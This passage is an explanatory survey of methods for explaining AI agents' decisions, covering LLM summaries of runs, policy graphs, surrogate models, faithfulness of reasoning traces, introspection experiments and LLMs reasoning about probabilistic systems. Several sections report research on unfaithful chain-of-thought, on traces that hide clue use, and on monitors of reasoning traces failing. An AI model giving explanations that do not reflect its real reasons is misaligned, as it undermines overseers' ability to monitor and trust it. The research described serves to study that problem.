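Users may also want to know how an agent generally behaves, but a path through a decision tree explains only one decision. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead uses a language model to summarise many runs at once. Software first describes each observation and action in a sentence, such as where the agent sees a key or that it turns left. GPT-4-turbo then reads 50 runs and describes the agent's strategy.

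The model writes ten summaries because the wording and content vary from one attempt to the next. Another program represents each summary as a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and picks the one fifth closest to the centre. According to Admoni and colleagues, summaries near the centre are more general and those further out contain more detail, so this choice is a compromise between generality and detail.

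The SySLLM study tested seven agents in small grid worlds. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent assigned to them and wrote their own summaries. Each expert point that SySLLM's summary matched counted as 1, and a partial match counted as 0.5. SySLLM covered 81% of the experts' points. The experts then judged the points in SySLLM's summaries that they had not made themselves. Overall, they supported 82% of SySLLM's points. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

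These scores measure agreement between observers. The experts had seen far fewer runs than the language model, so a point they rejected could still be a real pattern. They also had no access to the policy, so they might have misread the behaviour in the same ways as the language model. The agents' training provides a partial check on the summaries. One agent could see only the three-by-three area around it, and the language model's summary correctly described it as reacting only to nearby objects. But the language model had been given descriptions of what the agent could see, which may have made this pattern easy to identify.

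Admoni and colleagues then compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS, an established method that makes a video of important moments from an agent's runs. Of 192 participants, 75.5% found the text better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent among three videos, the two methods did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. With the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

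Their comments may explain this confidence. One participant wrote that the agent sometimes turned corners for no apparent reason and that "The summary explains why". Another believed the text had revealed the code the agent was using. The language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was an inference.

The later version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), adds two agents from the game Crafter. Their runs can be too long for the language model to read at once, so it summarises the recordings in parts and then summarises the summaries. Each round of summarising can lose rare behaviour, which is often what people ask about. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent.

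### Counting instead of interpreting

Intention-aware policy graphs don't need a language model. They describe an agent with probabilities that a program calculates by counting observations of its behaviour, so anyone can trace a probability back to those observations.

A person first decides how to describe the states. For Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, record what the agent and its partner are holding, the contents of each pot, the direction of the nearest onion, dish, soup, pot and service counter, and roughly where the partner is. Every state with the same description becomes one node in the graph. The program then goes through 1,500 recorded games and estimates

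P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s).

This is the probability that an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′. The first factor describes the agent's policy and the second describes how the world responds. If the agent was in state s 100 times, took action a in 80 of those and then reached s′ in 60 of the 80, the factors are 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.6.

The user then proposes a desire d that the agent might have. It consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d, such as holding soup at the service counter and handing it over. The agent's intention to fulfil d, written I_d(s), is the probability that, starting from s, it will reach one of those states and take that action there:

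I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way, and P(path) is the product of the probabilities of its steps. To avoid tracing endless loops, the program works backwards from S_d and stops when the remaining contributions become negligible.

The user also sets a commitment threshold C, and the explainer attributes an intention only if I_d(s) is at least C. In one example, the agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention to serve is 0.505. The explainer attributes that intention to the agent with C at 0.5, but would not with C at 0.51. The value is low because the partner is near the dishes and may be about to serve the soup itself, in which case the agent often gives way.

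Two measures show what a given threshold costs:

- **Attributed intention probability** is how much of the time the agent is in a state where the explainer can attribute an intention to it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use it to measure how much of the behaviour they can interpret.
- **Expected intention** is the average of I_d(s) over those states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. This is their measure of reliability, because it estimates how often the agent goes on to do what the explainer says it intends.

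Raising the threshold C makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. However, expected intention, the measure of reliability, can never be lower than C because it averages only values that have passed this threshold. It is also calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so if these are wrong, it is wrong too. Comparing the attributed intentions with new recordings would be a stronger test.

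### Wanting and being able to

The ambiguity that Montese described, between what an agent favours and what is merely easy to reach, arises because I_d(s) multiplies the probabilities of the agent's choices by those of the world's responses. Suppose an agent carrying soup has a 0.8 probability of reaching the counter on its next step and, once there, a 0.9 probability of handing over the soup. If either step fails, it never delivers the soup. Its intention to serve is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 0.8 could mean that the agent always heads for the counter but its partner blocks the way 20% of the time, or that the way is always clear but the agent heads for the counter only 80% of the time.

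The same thing happened in the Overcooked experiments. In one kitchen, one agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions from a slow partner, and the graph attributed no intention to it while it waited. The agent on the other side could not reach the pots or the service counter, so its intentions to cook and serve were zero. In the better of the two pairs, that agent must have been passing ingredients over the counter, since the pair delivered plenty of soup. Adding "pass an onion" to the list of desires would give this agent an intention, but someone would have to think of adding it.

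The calculation behind the why-answers has a related problem, which is that an action can seem better justified when the agent is less committed to it. To explain an action, the program compares I_d(s) with its expected value after the action. If the agent always heads for the counter, the value is 0.72 before and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 after, so the action appears to contribute nothing. If the way is clear and the agent heads there only 80% of the time, the value rises from 0.72 to 0.9. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues partly make up for this by also calculating how likely an action is to raise I_d(s), which is 80% for the committed agent.

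One fix is to compare the agent's score with the best score any policy could achieve from the same state. The graph stores the agent's choices separately from the world's responses, so a program can replace the choices with the best ones without changing the responses. When the partner blocks the way, the best possible score is 0.8, and the agent achieves 90% of it. When the way is clear, the best possible score is 1, and the agent achieves 72% of it.

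This works only if the graph contains the effects of actions the agent rarely or never took. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose a policy that deliberately tries those actions, which would give P(s′ | do(a), s), the probability of reaching state s′ when the agent is made to take action a in state s. It would also allow answers to why-not and what-if questions about actions missing from the graph. But this requires running experiments in the agent's environment, which an observer with only recordings can't do.

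### Where the surrogate departs from the agent

The decision tree and the policy graph are both surrogate models, so an explanation drawn from either applies to the agent only where the surrogate matches the agent's behaviour. SySLLM uses the language model's summary in a similar way, without a separate surrogate.

If a decision tree chooses the same action as a robot in 99% of 10,000 recorded decisions, it still gets 100 wrong, and these are more likely to be the unusual decisions that prompt people to ask for an explanation. An explainer should therefore check whether the tree reproduces the decision in question and report any mismatch.

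Even a tree that matches every recorded decision may base those decisions on different features than the robot's policy does, just as two policies could produce the same log of corridor choices. If the rooms with rubble in the recordings were also the unexplored ones, a tree could test for rubble or for unexplored rooms and fit equally well. The language model's explanation would then be that the robot was clearing rubble or that it was exploring, depending on which test the fitting program chose.

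The recordings may also omit the real reason for an action. For example, they may show the people in a corridor but not a delivery robot's battery level. If the robot turns back when its battery is low, and this tends to happen in the late afternoon when the corridor is busy, a surrogate may attribute its turning back to the crowd. A policy graph can have the same problem if the person who chooses its descriptions leaves out something the agent responds to. If an agent gives way only when its partner is within two steps, but the graph records only the partner's direction, the agent's behaviour will look inconsistent.

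A surrogate that can act on its own allows a further test. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the policy graph play the game in place of the agent and compare the rewards:

ΔR = E[R(agent)] − E[R(surrogate)]

A large difference in reward between the surrogate and the agent shows that the surrogate has missed something. Sometimes the surrogate earned more than the agent, which was taken as a sign that it had captured a different policy. Equal rewards would not prove that the policies were the same, because different strategies can earn the same reward.

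Access to the agent makes it possible to build a better surrogate. In their later versions, Zhang and colleagues fit the tree with DAgger, a standard method that also collects states the tree reaches when it acts, since one wrong action can lead to states the agent never visited. But DAgger normally requires running the agent to find out what it would do in those states. The first 2023 version used only recorded runs, so it is closer to what an outsider could do. The strategy tests were also relatively easy for a decision tree because the robots followed simple rules. A neural network with hundreds of inputs would be harder to imitate, and a tree large enough to do so might be too complicated to explain.

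Researchers are also trying to test the final text against the agent's behaviour. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that lists the conditions under which an agent takes each action and measures how well those conditions represent the data. Yang et al. (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to explain decisions and report that its explanations help people and other language models predict the agent's decisions. Both approaches can expose an explanation that fits the behaviour badly, but they can't detect when an explanation fits the behaviour well and still gives the wrong reasons for it.

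Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe how the agent decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. This argument is reasonable for someone who shares a building with a robot and wants to know where it will go next. It is less convincing for an engineer fixing the robot or an investigator assigning blame, because removing a false cause will not change the behaviour. An explainer that has only recordings can tell them what the robot usually did in similar situations and which reasons would fit, but it should present those reasons as hypotheses.

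## The case for letting a language-model planner explain itself

When an agent's planner is a language model, a recording of the agent can include the reasoning that the planner wrote before the agent acted. For example, if a language model plans the delivery robot's trips, it might write before a trip with a 10-minute deadline that corridor A is sometimes blocked, that a blockage would make the parcel late, and that the robot will therefore take corridor B. This text provides a candidate reason for the choice without anyone having to fit a decision tree.

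The reasoning trace that a planner writes can also influence what it does next, because the trace becomes part of its input. Supporters of this design add that no outside explainer has comparable access to the planner. This argument matters only for computation that the planner did not write down, because anyone can read the trace.

### Three sources of explanation

A self-explaining planner can offer three kinds of text, each with a different causal relation to the action:

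- A **reasoning trace** comes before the action and is part of the input from which the model computes it. It can be a cause of the action, but the model may also have settled on the action without it.
- An **explicit plan** goes to a separate program, the executor, which carries it out. It causes the actions to the extent that the executor follows it.
- An **answer given afterwards** cannot have caused the action. It is reliable only if it draws on something that did, such as a stored trace.

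### Tasks that need a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), sometimes has to contain part of the real reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, results pass only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another. To reason through a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace and take them in again at the first layer.

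Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and merely tending to. A planner might be able to choose between two corridors within its layers, in which case its written reason could be optional. It probably could not schedule forty deliveries with competing deadlines that way. Even when a task requires writing, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Fewer tasks also need a written trace as models learn to do more without one.

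METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others hid it, for example in an exchange of emails about a brainteaser. METR also measured whether each model could decode each clue without writing anything.

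When models had to write out their reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always showed that they had used it. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the model plausibly left out both the decoding steps and the fact that it was using a clue. This standard is lenient, because a trace with all the main steps passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. Under a stricter standard, which required the trace to mention the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. Traces therefore seem to be better evidence of how a model worked something out than of where it got its premises.

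In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic reported that reasoning traces were on average less faithful on harder questions. But a hard question can come with an easy hint, and METR found that the hints it copied from Anthropic's tests were all easy enough to use without a trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a reader of the trace could miss what mattered even though the model needed the trace to reach the answer.

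### Changing the trace to see whether the action changes

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace causes an action by altering the trace and checking whether the action changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early study of this kind, found that models relied heavily on their traces in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents that had to archive log files without touching locked ones. A background program sometimes locked or unlocked a file and announced which file it had changed, but not the file's new state, which the agent could work out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

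The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. In a set of saved situations, the model's own reasoning cut the violation rate from 49% to 6%, while an equally long row of dots left it at 47%.

Mouseli and Moayedi then took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but with reasoning written for the other history it did so in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Its action followed the reasoning even when the reasoning contradicted the facts in the prompt. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, did the same in this test, but swapping had little effect on it when the lock had changed since the start. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 396 mismatched pairs of prompts and reasoning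 traces. When about 90% of a trace was transplanted, the agent's preferred action matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of cases.

These results are good evidence that traces can cause actions, but they don't show that every sentence in a trace is a reason for the action. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks in a finished trace, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have acted on the trace's conclusion about what to do. A statement such as "the file is unlocked" may still have shaped that conclusion while the model was writing the trace, but editing the finished trace can't show whether it did.

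In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more misleading pattern in the board game four-in-a-row. They deleted paragraphs from three models' reasoning traces and had each model choose its move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%.

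The researchers then restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, and the choice changed in less than 5% of turns. Restoring the paragraphs that looked further ahead made almost no additional difference. Someone who asks why the model made a move might be shown a passage about the opponent's reply and the win that would follow. That passage is probably not the reason for the move, even though it is part of the trace and was written before the move.

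### What a written plan can explain

Some agents separate planning from execution. The language model writes a plan, and an executor turns it into movements or commands. If the plan is the executor's only input, then

plan = planner(situation)

action = executor(plan)

The only information about the planner in the second line is the plan it wrote. Everything that influenced the planner, written or not, could affect the actions only by changing the plan. The plan and the executor's rules therefore completely explain the actions. If the robot turns right in the lobby, that is because the plan's first step is to go to corridor B, which is on the right.

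The same property prevents the plan from explaining why the planner chose it. A planner that chose corridor B to be on time and one that never uses corridor A could both write "Go to corridor B, follow it to the end and hand over the parcel", just as two policies could produce the same log. Adding "because A may be blocked" to the plan would not help, since the executor could carry out the steps without that clause, and the planner could have written it for many reasons. On the ladder of intentions that Montese uses, explaining the plan requires going up a level, to the trace or the planner.

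The division between planner and executor also affects what-if questions. An engineer can run the executor on the old plan to see what it would do at a locked door. But if someone asks about a 15-minute deadline, the old plan still leads to corridor B, so the engineer has to run the planner again to see whether the plan would change. One run may not be enough, because language models can give different outputs for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The faithful answer might be that the planner chose corridor A in eight runs out of ten.

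An executor usually has its own sensor readings as well as the plan, and the explanation has to include them. If the executor is another language model, it may also ignore a step or fill a gap in the plan from its training. A tester could check how closely it follows plans by giving it one written for a different situation, as in the file experiment.

An agent can also act on its old notes after they have stopped being true. Mouseli and Moayedi selected cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a background program then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if its notes were still in the prompt, and in 10 if they were not. To explain many of those mistakes, an investigator would need the old note as well as the latest observation.

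### Asking the planner afterwards

When the planner is questioned after the trip, it starts a new computation, which may not have access to the original reasoning. The standard chat format of the Qwen3 models, for example, removes earlier reasoning from the prompt. If the designer keeps that reasoning, the planner can quote it. Otherwise, it may infer a plausible reason from its action, as an outside interpreter would, or it may introspect by drawing on its internal state.

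Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report.
- This influence is internal, meaning that the model did not infer its state by reading its own output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not merely blurt out a word that the state makes likely.

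A user who wants a faithful explanation needs only the first two conditions to hold. A planner that reads its stored trace and reports it correctly fails the third, but its answer can still be right.

To test whether Anthropic's Claude models can introspect, Lindsey altered their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. He recorded the pattern associated with a word, added it to the activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The publicly released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

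In another experiment, closer to asking an agent about its behaviour, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer about whether it had meant the word depended partly on its earlier internal state. But when it explained why the word had come to mind, it made up the explanation.

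*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that the open model Gemma3-27B detects injections through one group of internal features, which responds to the disturbance and suppresses a second group that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The model names the concept through a different mechanism. The ability to detect injections appeared only after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That training also seems to limit the ability, perhaps by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. However, the model both detected the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

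*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also finds that altering a model's internal state can change its reports while the visible text stays the same. Sceptics reply that the models may be detecting only that something is abnormal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input.

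Noticing a foreign concept is very different from reporting why a decision was made, and knowing the relevant facts isn't enough either. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file task, when Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, nearly all of its violations on log files involved files that the history plainly showed were locked. When they asked the model about the state of such files, it answered almost perfectly. The agent could therefore correctly say that a file was locked without explaining why it had moved it.

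### Training models to describe their own computations

Developers can train models to describe their decisions accurately if they don't do so by default. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model, then trained a copy of it to predict the results. The copy learned to answer three types of question: what a pattern in the model's activations represents, how replacing part of the activations affects the output, and how removing part of the input affects it.

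The last type is the most useful for explaining decisions. The input was a multiple-choice question followed by a line such as "Hint: A", and the copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and if so, to what. This is a what-if question about the situation, so the prediction can be checked by rerunning the model without the hint.

| Who predicts Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Hint removed: fully correct | Activations replaced: fully correct |
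|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers chose the questions so that about half the answers changed. An ordinary language model's account of what influenced it is therefore a poor guide to what training could achieve.

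The gap between the first two rows suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but similarity between models may account for much of the advantage. When they trained models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the less similar Qwen3-8B did worse. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also discusses research that attributes a model's apparent self-knowledge largely to similarity. The source of the advantage matters little to a user, because an accurate prediction is useful whichever model makes it. But the evidence for similarity weakens the claim that only the planner can explain itself, since a closely related model might be able to explain it too.

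The trained copy also differs slightly from the model it describes. Li and colleagues trained only the explainer, so a robot built this way would have a planner and a separate explainer that started out identical. Their tests covered short answers, not agents that reason at length and act repeatedly. Lindsey mentions an experiment closer to agents' decisions, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options according to randomly generated weights. The model could then report those weights without seeing its own choices, and further training improved its reports. A delivery planner might similarly learn to report how much weight it gives to lateness.

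Li and colleagues still recommend checking such reports with experiments when the stakes are high.

### Explanation as a conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the model a more active role, in which it infers what the user knows over several turns of conversation and uses this to help the user understand the model. A robot's planner might infer that a new employee has never seen corridor A blocked, and mention without being asked that it can be.

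The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging such conversations partly by simulation accuracy. Because conversations differ between users, they also suggest having the model end each one with a written summary that others can check. They accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so methods that examine a model's internals may be better for safety-critical uses or for models that might deceive.

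They also concede that models do not know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences but often can't state the rules. They suggest that the user and the model can find out together, with the user posing hypothetical cases and the model predicting what it would do. This would be more convincing if someone also ran the planner on those cases, because otherwise the user might only learn what the model predicts about itself.

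### Text that need not report its causes

All forms of self-explanation face an objection in principle. A language model is trained first to continue text as people would and then to give answers that receive good ratings, and neither stage compares an explanation with the computation behind the action. Suppose the planner chose corridor B only because its instructions mentioned B last. An explanation about blockages would be more typical of human writing and would probably get better ratings than the truth, so training would favour it. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and may be shaped by a tendency to please the user. Many researchers nevertheless treat reasoning traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 17 of the 27 papers it examined on autonomous systems did so.

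Defenders can reply that the objection applies less to the traces of reasoning models. As Korbak and colleagues point out, developers can reward such a model for its results without rating the trace, so that training shapes the trace mainly by how much it helps the model get those results. This depends on developers' restraint, since rewarding traces for being short or inoffensive could make them less faithful. Even rewarding only the final answer for looking good may affect the trace, because largely the same weights produce both. The reply also does little to defend answers given afterwards, because they are the kind of text that people rate.

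Li and colleagues offer a more direct remedy for later answers because they trained their explainers on experimental results rather than people's ratings. This training has been shown to work only for the kinds of question it covered. Mayne and colleagues liken a self-explanation to a surrogate model, which is worth having if it helps people predict behaviour. That is a good reason to give users self-explanations, but a surrogate can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the cause.

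The case for letting a planner explain itself is strongest when the planner needs its trace, developers have not trained the trace to look good, and the explainer can read all of it. Users often can't get the full trace. Chen and colleagues excluded 13 of their 27 models from the analysis because complete traces were not available. Companies that sell proprietary models provide only summaries that omit intermediate steps, and a user who relies on such a summary can't tell whether it leaves out the step that decided the action.

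## Whether a language model can answer without running the system

When no trace is available, a language model has to work out its answer from a description of the agent and its surroundings. The translator and investigator designs instead have a solver or simulator compute the answer, but that requires a formal model or access to the agent. If a capable language model could reach the same answer by reasoning, the solver or simulator would be unnecessary. Gross and Spieker tested part of this idea by comparing language models' answers with exact results.

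### How a model checker gets exact results

A simulation estimates an agent's chance of reaching its goal from a sample of runs, while a probabilistic model checker calculates it exactly from a formal description of every state, action and transition probability. Two equations link V(s), the best achievable chance from state s, and Q(s, a), the best chance if the agent starts with action a:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

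V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) among the available actions

The sum is over every possible next state s′. V is 1 at the goal and 0 in any state from which the goal cannot be reached.

Suppose a delivery robot at point s on a wet floor has to reach a door. If it drives directly, it reaches the door with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets permanently stuck in a drain. If it takes a detour, it always gets to point t. From t, it reaches the door with probability 0.8, gets stuck in the drain with probability 0.1, and slides back to s with probability 0.1.

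The direct route has a value of Q(s, direct) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The detour is worth as much as being at t:

Q(s, detour) = V(t) = 0.8 + 0.1 × V(s)

If the detour is the better choice, V(s) equals Q(s, detour), so V(s) = 0.8 + 0.1 × V(s). Solving this gives V(s) = 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.889, which is higher than 0.8, so the detour is the best action. Someone who forgot that the robot gets another try after sliding back would value both routes at 0.8 and call them equally good.

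### The questions and the choice of hard cases

Gross and Spieker asked ten kinds of question. In the robot example, the best action is the detour, the full ranking is the detour followed by the direct route, and the probability of success is 0.889. The other main kinds need some explanation:

- **Dead end:** a state with V(s) = 0, such as the drain. The language model has to say whether a set of states contains one.
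- **Bottleneck:** a state that every successful run passes through. To check this, the model checker turns the state into a trap and recalculates. Trapping the robot at t would lower its chances from 0.889 to 0.8, so t is not a bottleneck.
- **Safer state:** whichever of two states has the lower danger, D(s), which is the lowest achievable probability of ending up somewhere unsafe. This needs its own calculation, because a robot that never moves may be perfectly safe and still never arrive.

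Most states make easy questions, so Gross and Spieker scored the candidates for difficulty and used up to 20 of the hardest for each kind of question in each environment. For best-action questions, the difficulty is

1 − (number of best actions ÷ number of available actions).

This is 0.5 for the robot at s, and would be 0.75 if only one of four actions were best. For rankings, it is 1 minus the smallest gap between neighbouring values, so the gap of 0.089 between the two routes gives 0.911. For bottlenecks, they preferred states that lie on many paths, because these look like bottlenecks even when another path avoids them.

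This selection had a modest effect. Scores were lower than for randomly chosen cases in 34% of comparisons, higher in 28% and equal in the rest.

### Results by environment and question

Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, scored 85% overall, and Gemma 4 31B, a mid-size model, scored 70%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 43%, compared with 51% for random answers. On randomly chosen cases, it did about as well as random answers (55% against 54%), so it fell below them only on the hard cases.

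| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, goat and cabbage (river-crossing puzzle) | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Water jug (measuring puzzle) | 98% | 68% | 52% |
| Transporter (pick-up and delivery) | 90% | 75% | 57% |
| Stock market (trading) | 90% | 78% | 45% |
| Frozen lake (slippery grid) | 82% | 76% | 42% |
| Dam (water-level control) | 74% | 63% | 42% |
| Job shop (scheduling) | 59% | 64% | 53% |

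Qwen3.5 did best on two famous puzzles, which probably appeared many times in its training data. It did worst on job shop, where tasks take a random amount of time and must finish by a deadline. There it named the best action in 25% of cases, while random answers were right in 30%. A real delivery robot has more in common with job shop than with the wolf-and-goat puzzle, so the 85% average may be too high for such agents.

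The next table averages the scores for eight of the ten kinds of question over the environments that include them.

| Question | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is success from here? | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| Which action is best? | 79% | 76% | 33% |
| Which action is worst? | 88% | 69% | 37% |
| How do all the actions rank? | 95% | 78% | 64% |
| Does this set contain a dead end? | 76% | 66% | 46% |
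| Is this state a bottleneck? | 100% | 89% | 54% |
| Which state is more promising? | 88% | 86% | 52% |
| Which state is safer? | 81% | 35% | 73% |

Some of these figures should be read with caution. Random answers scored twice as high as Gemma 4 31B on the safer-state question, probably because there were so few cases. In four of the seven environments, every model scored either 0 or 100% on that question. The scores also seem to include partial credit. Gross and Spieker write that an answer about the likelihood of success must equal V(s), yet random guesses, which would almost never match an exact probability, scored 54%. The overall 85% is therefore probably not the share of answers that were completely right.

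Dead-end questions are the most worrying for an explainer, because people want to know whether an agent could get stuck. They were also the hardest across all the models and both ways of choosing cases, with an average score of 59%. On job shop and the dam, Qwen3.5 scored 50%, the same as guessing.

The prompts may also have caused some failures. The sample prompt in the paper gives the size of a grid and the positions of the exit and the trap, but not how often the agent slips. If the real prompts also left this out, even a perfect reasoner could not have calculated some of the probabilities.

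### Stronger models on similar questions

None of these three models was among the most capable of 2026. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a related task, answering questions about Petri nets without tools. A Petri net is a diagram of a system in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Engineers use them to model factories, software and communication protocols. The questions have exact answers and involve no chance. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol used its highest reasoning setting and Gemma 4 31B its high setting.

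| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol: easy, medium, hard | Gemma 4 31B: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system reach a state where nothing can move? | 99%, 97%, 92% | 59%, 52%, 51% |
| How many states can it reach within three steps? | 98%, 96%, 86% | 14%, 2%, 0% |
| What is the fewest steps to a given target? | 92%, 82%, 53% | 34%, 0%, 0% |

The first question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, the mid-size model in Gross and Spieker's test, did about as well as guessing on the medium and hard versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 92% of the hard cases, where the nets had about 147 places on average. The gap is so large that Gross and Spieker's pass rates are a poor guide to what the best models can work out.

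The fewest-steps question, where GPT-5.6 Sol did worst, matters for why-not and what-if answers that compare the agent's plan with the best alternative. Grok 4.6 reached 77% on the hard version. Models' wrong answers were usually too low, and an explainer with this bias would tell users that an alternative was quicker than it was. In Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles, where models had to write out the moves, the solutions tended to be too long.

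High accuracy also depended on letting the model reason at length. Across all the hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% at its highest reasoning setting and 31% at its medium one. With internal reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even when it wrote a long derivation in its answer. Some of those derivations stated intermediate results without working them out, and a user reading only the text could easily mistake one for a real calculation.

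Koussios and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,960 failures by the first error in each. When models reasoned more, they made fewer mistakes in searching, counting and drawing conclusions, but misread the rules of the net about as often.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found less progress among open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about which actions are possible and what they change, but made little difference to answers about what the agent could ever reach or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The PetriBench results suggest that this limit applies to the models tested rather than to language models in general, although the two tests differ.

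The form of the question also affected accuracy. When the models reasoned before answering, they correctly answered 77% of yes-or-no questions about reachability, but only 28.5% of questions where they had to produce the answer themselves. Gross and Spieker's bottleneck questions were all yes-or-no or a choice between two states. An explainer usually isn't given candidate answers like these, because someone who asks why the robot went through the lobby has not suggested that the lobby is a bottleneck.

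Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, computed list of what was reachable, which raised its accuracy on reachability questions from 57% to 70%. When the model wrote its own program to compute the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because its code described the problem wrongly. When the program's list was right, the final answers were all correct. Running a program therefore helps only if the formal description of the problem is right, which is a reason to have experts write or check that description, as Kambhampati and colleagues proposed.

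### Predicting what a program will do

If a programmer wrote the agent's policy, the explainer may be able to read the code. It then has the information it needs, but it must still work out what the code would do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested whether models could do this without running the code, using 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests.

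GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning on, predicted the exact output in 93% of cases when the input led to a short run and in 77% when it led to a longer one. It was about 65% accurate when asked for the values of several variables at a point during the longer run. With reasoning off, the figures were 46%, 33% and 8%. The longer runs differed from the short ones in other ways too, such as the size of the numbers, so length alone may not explain the lower accuracy on them. On a routine from a widely used software library, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 6 of 120 attempts, and the other models were never right.

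These tasks resemble questions about a programmed agent. Answering "Which corridor would you have taken with 15 minutes?" means predicting the program's output on a new input, and answering "How likely did you think a blockage was when you turned?" means predicting a value partway through the run. Many robots' rules are much simpler than a contest program, and a good model would probably predict their results correctly nearly every time. But anyone who has the code can usually run it and get the exact answer, so a prediction is mainly useful when running the code would be slow or require unavailable equipment.

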